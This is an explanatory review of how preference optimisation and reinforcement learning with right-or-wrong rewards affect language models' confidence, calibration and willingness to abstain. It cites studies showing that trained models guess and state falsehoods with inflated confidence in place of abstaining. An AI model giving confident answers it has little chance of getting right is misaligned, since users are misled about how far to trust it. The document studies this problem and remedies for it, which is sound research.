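# Training language models to know when to abstain: confidence in preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

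## Background: confidence, abstention and how models are tuned

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. It produces well-learned facts and plausible guesses in the same fluent prose, so a reader often cannot tell them apart. Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is likely to be wrong or because nobody could determine it. Getting a model to abstain at the right moments requires a signal that tracks its chance of being right and training that rewards acting on that signal.

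Suppose the true probability p that a model answers correctly is 0.9 for question A, 0.6 for question B and 0.2 for question C. Each letter can stand for a single question asked repeatedly, since the model's answers vary between runs, or for a large set of questions of similar difficulty. A developer with an answer key can estimate p by grading many answers, but a user with only one answer needs some other way to estimate it.

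### How developers tune a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that this objective gives every token equal weight whatever its quality, so the resulting model cannot distinguish preferred outputs from unwanted ones. Developers then usually train it to imitate curated answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), which mostly teaches it the format of an answer. The later stages compare or score whole answers, and it is in these stages that developers can take confidence into account.

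Preference training is the older of these. People rank several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. They use these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people preferred. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage that follows, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting version by deducting more from the score the further it moves.

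The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Wang and colleagues describe a test at Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned language models against one of the two. The two reward models' scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward, where the one used for tuning scored the language models too highly.

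Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes both kinds of preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. How confident a model sounds is part of its style, so preference tuning can change it without changing how often the model is right.

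When a program can check answers, developers can train a model without preference data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its model was trained this way because every training prompt allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the need for a reward model whose noise could swamp the updates. Factual answers are harder to check than mathematics or code. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, note that an exact-match grader fails a valid answer if the reference list doesn't include that wording. Training therefore responds to the model's chance of passing the grader, which can be lower than its chance of being right.

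Much RLVR work uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of answers, 64 of them in that paper, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group of five answers to question B has three right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49, or about +0.82, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.6)/0.49, or about −1.22. The update makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. On question C, a group might contain only one right answer. The mean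 is then 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the right answer gets +2.0 and each wrong one −0.5. If all five answers are wrong, which happens on C about a third of the time, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

PPO, the RL algorithm that dominated earlier preference training, gets its baseline from a separate network, typically as large as the model itself. Dropping that network roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). The drawback is that an answer's advantage then depends on the other answers in its group, so the same reward can make an answer more likely in one group and less likely in another.

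### Three ways to read confidence

The confidence estimate that needs the least compute uses the token probabilities the model already calculates. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks with length. For example, four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) instead takes the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in this example. Another version asks the model whether its answer is true and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". The product and the geometric mean both measure how likely the text is, which may differ from how likely it is to be correct.

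Confidence can be estimated from agreement among repeated samples, which treats the model as a black box. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 runs, so the confidence is 0.6. This method takes ten runs instead of one, and it assigns high confidence to errors that the model repeats. If a model gives the same wrong answer to question C in eight of ten runs, that answer gets an agreement score of 0.8.

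Stated confidence is a probability, c, that the model writes out along with its answer. Users can read it without extra tools, and because it is part of the output, a reward can depend on it directly. But c may be unrelated to p, and much of the work on training for confidence is an attempt to make the two match.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. Three ways of assigning confidence to questions A, B and C show this, assuming the three questions are equally common.

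| Confidence on A, B and C | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 (equal to p) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 0.57, 0.57, 0.57 (the average success rate) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 (right order, far too high) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the last row the gaps are 0.09, 0.35 and 0.70, so the ECE is 0.38.

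The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, but even the first row scores 0.16, because each outcome is uncertain even when p is known exactly. The first two rows have the same ECE but different Brier scores. Terven and colleagues conclude that a better Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration, since the score also improves when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

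AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. Random confidence gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The first row reaches only 0.82 because the model sometimes gets A wrong and C right, and no confidence based only on the question could do better.

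The middle row illustrates the standard warning against relying on ECE. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that a constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy has zero calibration error, although it gives no information about any particular question. The constant is also calibrated only for that mix of questions. On A alone, 0.57 is too low by a third of the 0-to-1 scale.

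Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep its AUROC, and regards discrimination as less useful in deployment. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would put discrimination first. For abstention, their case seems stronger. A developer with some graded answers can correct the bottom row of the table by mapping 0.99 to 0.9, 0.95 to 0.6 and 0.90 to 0.2, but no rescaling of the middle row can separate A from C. Calibration matters in its own right when a person or another program takes the stated confidence at face value.

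Measured this way, the three readings of confidence can differ widely. Matta and colleagues compared them on 1,500 short factual questions, using one Qwen reasoning model and 16 samples per question. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.825. The true-or-false version of token probability had 0.596 and stated confidence 0.559, barely better than chance, with most of the scores at the extremes.

That result comes from one model on hard questions, and whether token probabilities or stated confidence performs better can depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average AUROC of token probability was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so the choice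 of prompt determined which method looked better on average. A claim that one method beats the other therefore means little unless the exact prompt is reported.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting alone does not consistently stop models from stating too much confidence, which is one reason to try training.

### Not knowing, not answerable, not allowed

Question C has an answer, and the model usually gets it wrong. Other questions have no answer as posed. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the case of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg/kg of prednisone and who asks how much to give her. Without the dog's weight, nobody can say. Their benchmark covers six such situations: questions with no agreed answer, false premises, events too recent for the training data, matters of personal view, missing details, and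 unclear intent. (The recent events fit awkwardly, since anyone with a newspaper could answer those.)

More training data might raise p on question C to 0.9, but it can't supply the dog's weight. Confidence may not reveal that the weight is missing, because a model that assumes a typical weight without saying so can give the same dose every time. In the survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) remark that answerability is hard to capture in terms of model confidence.

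Wen and colleagues also count refusals that protect safety, privacy or other human values as abstention. Many papers follow that usage, but such refusals do not depend on p. A model may refuse to explain how to make a poison even when it would almost certainly get the recipe right. Abstention in the narrower sense excludes these refusals, and an evaluation that treats every "I can't help with that" as a sign of low confidence will give misleading results.

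For questions that do have answers, two numbers measure the effect of abstention: coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If A, B and C are equally common, answering everything gives full coverage and a selective risk of 43%. Abstaining on C lowers coverage to 67% and risk to 25%, and answering only A lowers them to 33% and 10%. Neither number means much alone, since a model that abstains on everything gives no wrong answers but is useless.

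How many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors depends on discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at about 0.95 and above.

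The best point on that trade-off depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is the error penalty. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above the answer threshold, t = λ/(1+λ). With a penalty of 1, t is 0.5, so the best policy is to answer A and B and abstain on C. The usual RLVR reward sets λ to 0, so t is also 0 and even C is worth guessing.

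## Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

Under the usual RLVR reward, the expected reward for answering equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. This is 0.9 for question A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C, while "I don't know" earns 0 on all three. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

GRPO turns that difference into updates. Suppose that on C the model produces one right guess, three wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The right guess again gets an advantage of +2.0, and the abstention gets −0.5, the same as each wrong guess. But the four guesses average +0.125, because one was right. Over many such groups, the model learns to guess more often and abstain less.

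The pressure to guess weakens as p falls, because a group without a right answer provides no training signal. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday at random, only about 16% of groups of 64 guesses will contain the right date. So on nearly hopeless questions, the reward rarely encourages guessing, but it doesn't discourage it either. A model can still learn to guess on questions like C and then do the same on these.

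### The argument of Kalai and colleagues

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic in a wider explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The explanation has two parts, one about pretraining and one about what happens afterwards.

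The pretraining part compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half random plausible errors. Any language model can sort them: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which the proof sets at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

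rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. The middle term is small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. That leaves the misclassification rate. A model can tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, so it rarely misspells. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if a true date is missing from the training data, the model can't distinguish it from a false one.

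As a rule of thumb from the proof, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts that follow no pattern should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors. Pretraining therefore leaves a model with many questions like C.

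Later training could teach the model to abstain on them. The second part of the argument is that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave none, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. The exception, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user should score 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors 5 or 6, so a hallucination may still outscore "I don't know". Adding a separate hallucination test changes little if all the other scores still favour guessing.

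Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model received the questions twice, once on their own and once with an instruction to make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
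| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the plain questions came from abstaining rather than from knowing less. Guessing raised its accuracy by about 6 points and its error rate by 56 points, so roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right. An error penalty of only about 0.1 would have cancelled the gain.

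### Objections

A language model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining, as *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) points out. But rewards can still change how often it abstains, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens. The GRPO update on question C lowers the probability of that string without anything resembling a choice, and a different reward could raise it in the same way. So the mechanism doesn't support the paper's conclusion that incentives can shape the style of a model's output but cannot remove the need to produce something.

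OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, disputes claims that hallucinations are inevitable or will disappear as models become more accurate. It argues that models can always abstain, and that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer. The lower bound above is consistent with this because it applies to calibrated pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would be of little use, so the practical question is how many right answers a model must give up to avoid hallucinating. Web search raises p on many questions, but right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing when the search finds nothing.

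A harder objection to answer is that the argument doesn't establish how much of the problem incentives cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway as causes, but don't separate the two empirically. Reward models that favour confident wording also encourage guessing, so right-or-wrong grading is not the only incentive involved.

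The claim about benchmarks has a similar gap. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four frontier models, in which the model generates two answers and abstains unless it judges them consistent. This lowered accuracy on SimpleQA for all four models, with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. When scoring deducted a point for each error, the same method raised all four scores. A developer who adopted it would therefore score lower on an accuracy leaderboard, but the experiment doesn't show whether developers have rejected such methods for that reason. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it scored below the older o4-mini on plain SimpleQA questions.

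In RLVR, the right-or-wrong score is itself the reward, so it affects every update to the model. The argument that this scoring teaches guessing therefore needs no assumption about how companies respond to leaderboards.

### Sharpening

The same reward can also make a model more confident without any question of abstention arising. It depends on the total probability of right answers and is indifferent to how that total divides among them. Suppose the model reaches the right answer to B by one method 40% of the time and by another 20% of the time, and reaches a wrong answer the remaining 40%. As a simplification, give each of these three responses its own adjustable score, which determines its probability. The average push on a response is then its probability times the gap between its reward and the mean reward of 0.6:

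- common right method: 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.16
- rare right method: 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.08
- wrong answer: 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24

The scores of both correct methods rise, but the more common method's score rises twice as fast, so the gap between them widens. Training tends to concentrate probability on one way of answering, an effect known as sharpening.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, go further and state that every optimal solution puts all the probability on a single response. This claim is too strong, because any split between the two right methods earns the full reward. The objective therefore permits a collapse onto one response but does not require it. A KL penalty or a bonus for varied output discourages this collapse.

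Sharpening does no harm on B, since the model's confidence and its chance of being right rise together. Ma and colleagues argue that the concentrated probabilities carry over to similar new questions, where the most probable response may be wrong. Token probabilities then approach 1 for both right and wrong answers.

To measure this, they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with GRPO. During training, the model's mean confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence differed little between answers. They also report an overconfidence error, which is like ECE but averages the gap only over groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across five mathematics benchmarks.

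| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

In the table, RLVR has a mixed effect on overconfidence. The overconfidence error rose for token probability but fell for stated confidence. ECE fell for both measures, as expected when accuracy rises by 11 points and confidence was already too high. AUROC also fell for both, which is probably the most important result for abstention because no rescaling can repair it. After training, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

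The mean confidence and the calibration errors are not directly comparable. A mean confidence of 0.98 at 60% accuracy would imply an ECE of at least 0.38, well above the reported 0.248, so Ma and colleagues, who also propose a training method called DCPO, must have computed the mean on different questions or with a different formula. The direction of the change seems credible, but its size is less certain.

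### What reasoning training does to abstention

Two studies from mid-2025 measured abstention directly, mainly on questions that have no answer as posed. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (May 2025) used PPO with the usual right-or-wrong reward to train four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but in the standard version of the training that reply never earned a reward.

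They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: word problems with missing or contradictory information, competition problems altered in similar ways, and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Abstention fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The abstention rate after training was 2% or lower in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set.

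Song and colleagues also tested a remedy. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some training problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded "I don't know" only on those problems. In a manual check, about 87% of the rewrites were sound. With 10% of the training data replaced by unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8%. The smallest model abstained on only 4% with this mixture and needed 30% unanswerable problems to learn to abstain reliably.

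This result is a more direct answer to *Incentives or Ontology?* than any argument about tokens, because changing which responses earned a reward changed how often the models abstained. Accuracy usually fell by a small but not negligible amount. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on grade-school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of the untuned Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

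The remedy is limited because it taught the models to recognise defective questions rather than a low p. On questions that have an answer, "I don't know" still earned 0, so guessing on C remained the better policy. Song and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but all of their answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would therefore have scored just as well.

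AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025, is broader. It draws on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Its main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A smaller language model classifies each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Across 20 models, size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

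The headline finding, that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, rests on two pairs of models: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B. Neither pair isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers of both reasoning models used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of imitating a reasoning model's style than about the effect of rewarding correct answers.

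Tülu 3, a family of open models, has a published checkpoint after each stage of tuning, so the effect of each stage can be measured. Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing context, and that the RLVR stage that followed reduced it. They found consistent results at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and suggest that optimising for a clear-cut reward harms the handling of uncertain questions. This fits the expected-value argument, although the evidence comes from a single training recipe.

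They also varied how long the models could reason. Raising s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but abstention stayed flat on one set of defective mathematics problems and worsened on another. For OpenAI's o1, different reasoning settings gave mixed results. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and in some cases the model invented the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. Both findings suggest that at least part of the failure comes from how the models have learned to act on their doubts. But the written doubts are only weak evidence, because s1's developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length. Counting its reasoning as part of the response produced more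 false abstentions.

Newer models still guess too much, but it's less clear that reinforcement learning is the cause. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models generally abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Unlike the Tülu experiment, this test had no earlier checkpoints to compare with the finished models, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the guessing. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the same questions, compared with 3% for o4-mini, which suggests that a developer can largely reverse the tendency to guess.

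## Confidence in preference training

Papers on preference training use "confidence" and "uncertainty" for two unrelated things, so a title often doesn't reveal which one a method deals with. Label certainty is the probability that the answer labelled as better is the one people really prefer, and developers can use it to decide how much each pair of answers should count. Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, whether through a stated probability, a hedge or an authoritative tone, and it can influence which answer is preferred. Only expressed confidence is directly relevant to whether a model abstains when it should.

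### The DPO loss

DPO offers the simplest view of label certainty. For each pair, it computes a preference margin, m:

m = β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The margin starts at 0 and rises as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

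loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ turns the margin into a probability. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which the probability that people prefer one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Under DPO, σ(m) is the implied probability that people prefer the answer labelled as preferred. It is 50% at the start of training, when the margin is 0, and 88% at a margin of 2.

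The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin m has magnitude 1 − σ(m), which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.12 at a margin of 2. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that it is greatest when the model in training favours the rejected answer more than the starting model did. This is useful if the label is right, but if it is wrong, the pair causes one of the largest updates. DPO can also keep lowering the probability of a rejected answer that is already unlikely, and the freed probability may go to answers that nobody compared.

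### A pair with a 70% reliable label

Suppose the label on one pair has a 70% chance of being right. If ten people had labelled the pair and split seven to three, plain DPO would settle on a margin m where σ(m) = 0.7, which gives m = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. But preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. With a single label, plain DPO keeps raising the margin without limit, as if the label were certain.

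The table compares the force on this pair's margin under plain DPO and four modified losses. A positive force raises the margin and a negative one lowers it.

| Loss | m = 0 | m = 0.85 | m = 2 | Margin stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | no limit |
| Weight of 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | no limit |
| Label smoothing, 30% flipped | 0.20 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Robust DPO, 30% flipped | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.87 | no limit |
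| Uncertainty penalty of 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.05 | no limit |

A weight multiplies the whole loss, so it changes how fast the margin rises but not where it ends up. The speed still matters because all pairs share the model's parameters and training stops after a limited number of steps. When two pairs push the parameters in opposite directions, the update tends to follow the pair with the higher weight.

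Label smoothing allows for a 30% chance that the label points the wrong way:

loss = −0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m)

The force is then 0.7 − σ(m). At the start it equals the force under a weight of 0.4, but it falls to zero at a margin of 0.85, the same stopping point as with ten labels, and reverses beyond that.

Robust DPO (rDPO) also allows for flipped labels, but it keeps pushing the margin m past 0.85. With 30% of labels flipped, its loss is −1.75 log σ(m) + 0.75 log σ(−m). Averaged over random flips, this equals the plain DPO loss on correct labels, so errors cancel across many pairs. On any single pair, however, the gradient is more than twice as large as under plain DPO. Stopping at 0.85 is sensible if the 30% reflects genuine disagreement about the pair, while rDPO fits better if people all agree and the annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button.

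The uncertainty penalty in the last row adds a fixed amount to the margin inside the loss, equal to the uncertainty about the preferred answer's reward minus the uncertainty about the rejected answer's. A pair therefore has less effect when the preferred answer's reward is more uncertain, and more effect when the rejected answer's is. If both are equally uncertain, the penalty cancels out and leaves plain DPO.

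All of these methods except plain DPO need an estimate of uncertainty. A simple one comes from the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers. A difference of 0.85, for example, implies a 70% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2024) instead runs a reward model many times with random parts switched off. If every run gives a probability of about 50%, the answers are hard to separate and more data won't help much. If half the runs give 95% and half give 5%, the average is still 50%, but the problem lies in the reward model and more data might settle it. These estimates can reflect the reward model's biases. Lee and colleagues found that low uncertainty was common among long responses, which also tended to earn higher rewards.

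### Weighting pairs by label certainty

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, developed confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO) to reduce the need for human labels. They first train a small language model on a set of human-labelled pairs, usually 30% of the data, so that it scores answers as a reward model does. The small model then labels the remaining pairs, and a larger model trains on those labels. Each pair's weight is

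weight = 2 × (σ(score difference) − 0.5)

A 70% preference from the small model gets a weight of 0.4, a 95% preference gets 0.9, and a 50% preference gets 0. Afzali and colleagues call this weight a well-calibrated confidence score, but the formula guarantees only that it lies between 0 and 1. The weight is calibrated only if the small model's preferences are calibrated.

Their main measure was how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting version's. They tested DPO, rDPO and a third loss called IPO on three datasets, using OPT and Qwen models of 13 and 14 billion parameters. The small models had 125 million and 500 million parameters. Weighting raised the average score by about 3.4 percentage points over the same labels without weights, and by about 3.3 points over human labels on the same pairs. With DPO alone, weighting beat the unweighted labels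 in four of six comparisons.

In a more surprising comparison, the baseline used human labels for all the data, while CW-PO still used them for only 30%. CW-PO scored higher in seven of eight tests with smaller models. On the helpfulness data, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.8% with CW-PO and 58.5% with human labels. Yet the small models agreed with the human labels on only about 63% to 69% of pairs. One explanation is that human labels are noisy and the small model averages out some of the noise. Another is that the reward model used for labelling and the one used for judging have similar biases that people don't share. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and each result comes from a single training run.

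Using the preference probability itself as the weight, which gives 0.5 to a pair whose responses are equally likely to be preferred, lowered the average score on three datasets from 72.7% to 69.4%. Keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of pairs also did worse than weighting them all.

### Margins and uncertainty penalties

Houliston and colleagues tested their penalties on GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. They estimated uncertainty with five reward models trained on overlapping parts of a dialogue dataset. The simple additive penalty performed about as well as plain DPO. The version they favoured multiplies each answer's implied reward by a factor that grows with its uncertainty. At the best setting, it raised the mean reward on 500 test prompts from −0.001 to 0.099. The dataset's preferred answers scored 0.306.

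They describe the multiplier as a way of weakening updates on uncertain pairs, but their gradient formula implies that it makes the model move faster on those pairs at first and limits only how far it eventually moves. If the factor is 1.3 for both answers, the gradient on the margin has size 0.65 at the start of training, instead of 0.5, and falls below that of plain DPO only after the margin passes about 1.1. The evidence for the method is weak, because the reward models that supplied the uncertainties also judged the results, and they picked the preferred answer on only 67% of test pairs.

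*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) separates the strength of a preference from uncertainty about it. The method, UNM-DPO, uses datasets in which annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer. A stronger preference sets a higher target for the margin, m, and each prompt also has a scale that represents uncertainty. One version of the loss uses (m − target)/scale, and the other uses m/scale − target. With a target of 1 and a scale of 2, the first expression turns positive at a margin of 1 and the second at a margin of 2. Dividing only the margin therefore requires a larger margin on prompts with a larger scale, which seems wrong if the scale measures how unreliable the labels are. Both versions keep raising the margin beyond the target, but with less force.

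One comparison per prompt is not enough to estimate a separate scale for each. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure each model's margins on the prompts it did not train on. They then train a small network to predict the scale, within a range of 0.5 to 2, from features of the prompt.

The best version subtracts the target first and divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length. On 800 test prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model scored its responses higher than those of plain DPO 65.3% of the time, counting ties as half. With the scale fixed at 1 for every prompt, the figure was 56.6%. Without the length correction, the learned scale helped much less, raising the figure from 54.8% to 55.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following judged by GPT-4.1, the best version won 21.6% of comparisons with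 GPT-4 Turbo after an adjustment for length, against 16.4% for DPO. All of these models were trained with one random seed.

The learned scale may not measure uncertainty about labels. Khorasani and colleagues note that it could also reflect task difficulty, unclear instructions or errors in the auxiliary models, and they prove that variation in response length alone can produce differences in scale. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) use the word "uncertainty" even more loosely in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*. They train the model to score preferred answers above a learned reference point and rejected answers below it, and interpret that reference point as an uncertainty penalty.

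### Label certainty does not teach abstention

None of these uses of label certainty is enough to make a model calibrated or willing to abstain. Even label smoothing, which makes σ(m) match the label's reliability, only calibrates a prediction about which of two answers people prefer, not the model's confidence that its own answer is right.

Suppose two answers to question C are both wrong, but one is much clearer. Almost all annotators prefer the clearer one, so the pair's label is 95% reliable and CW-PO gives the pair a weight of 0.9. Training then makes a wrong answer more likely, at close to full weight. Weighting could improve abstention if the dataset contained reliable comparisons between wrong answers and "I don't know", but the improvement would come from those comparisons. The main results for CW-PO and UNM-DPO measure which responses a judge prefers, so they provide no evidence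 about calibration.

### Reward models favour confident answers

Preference training can affect the confidence a model expresses, even when nobody intends it to. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. They asked each version to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions. Before preference training, the models used a wide range of scores. Afterwards, they mostly gave scores near the top.

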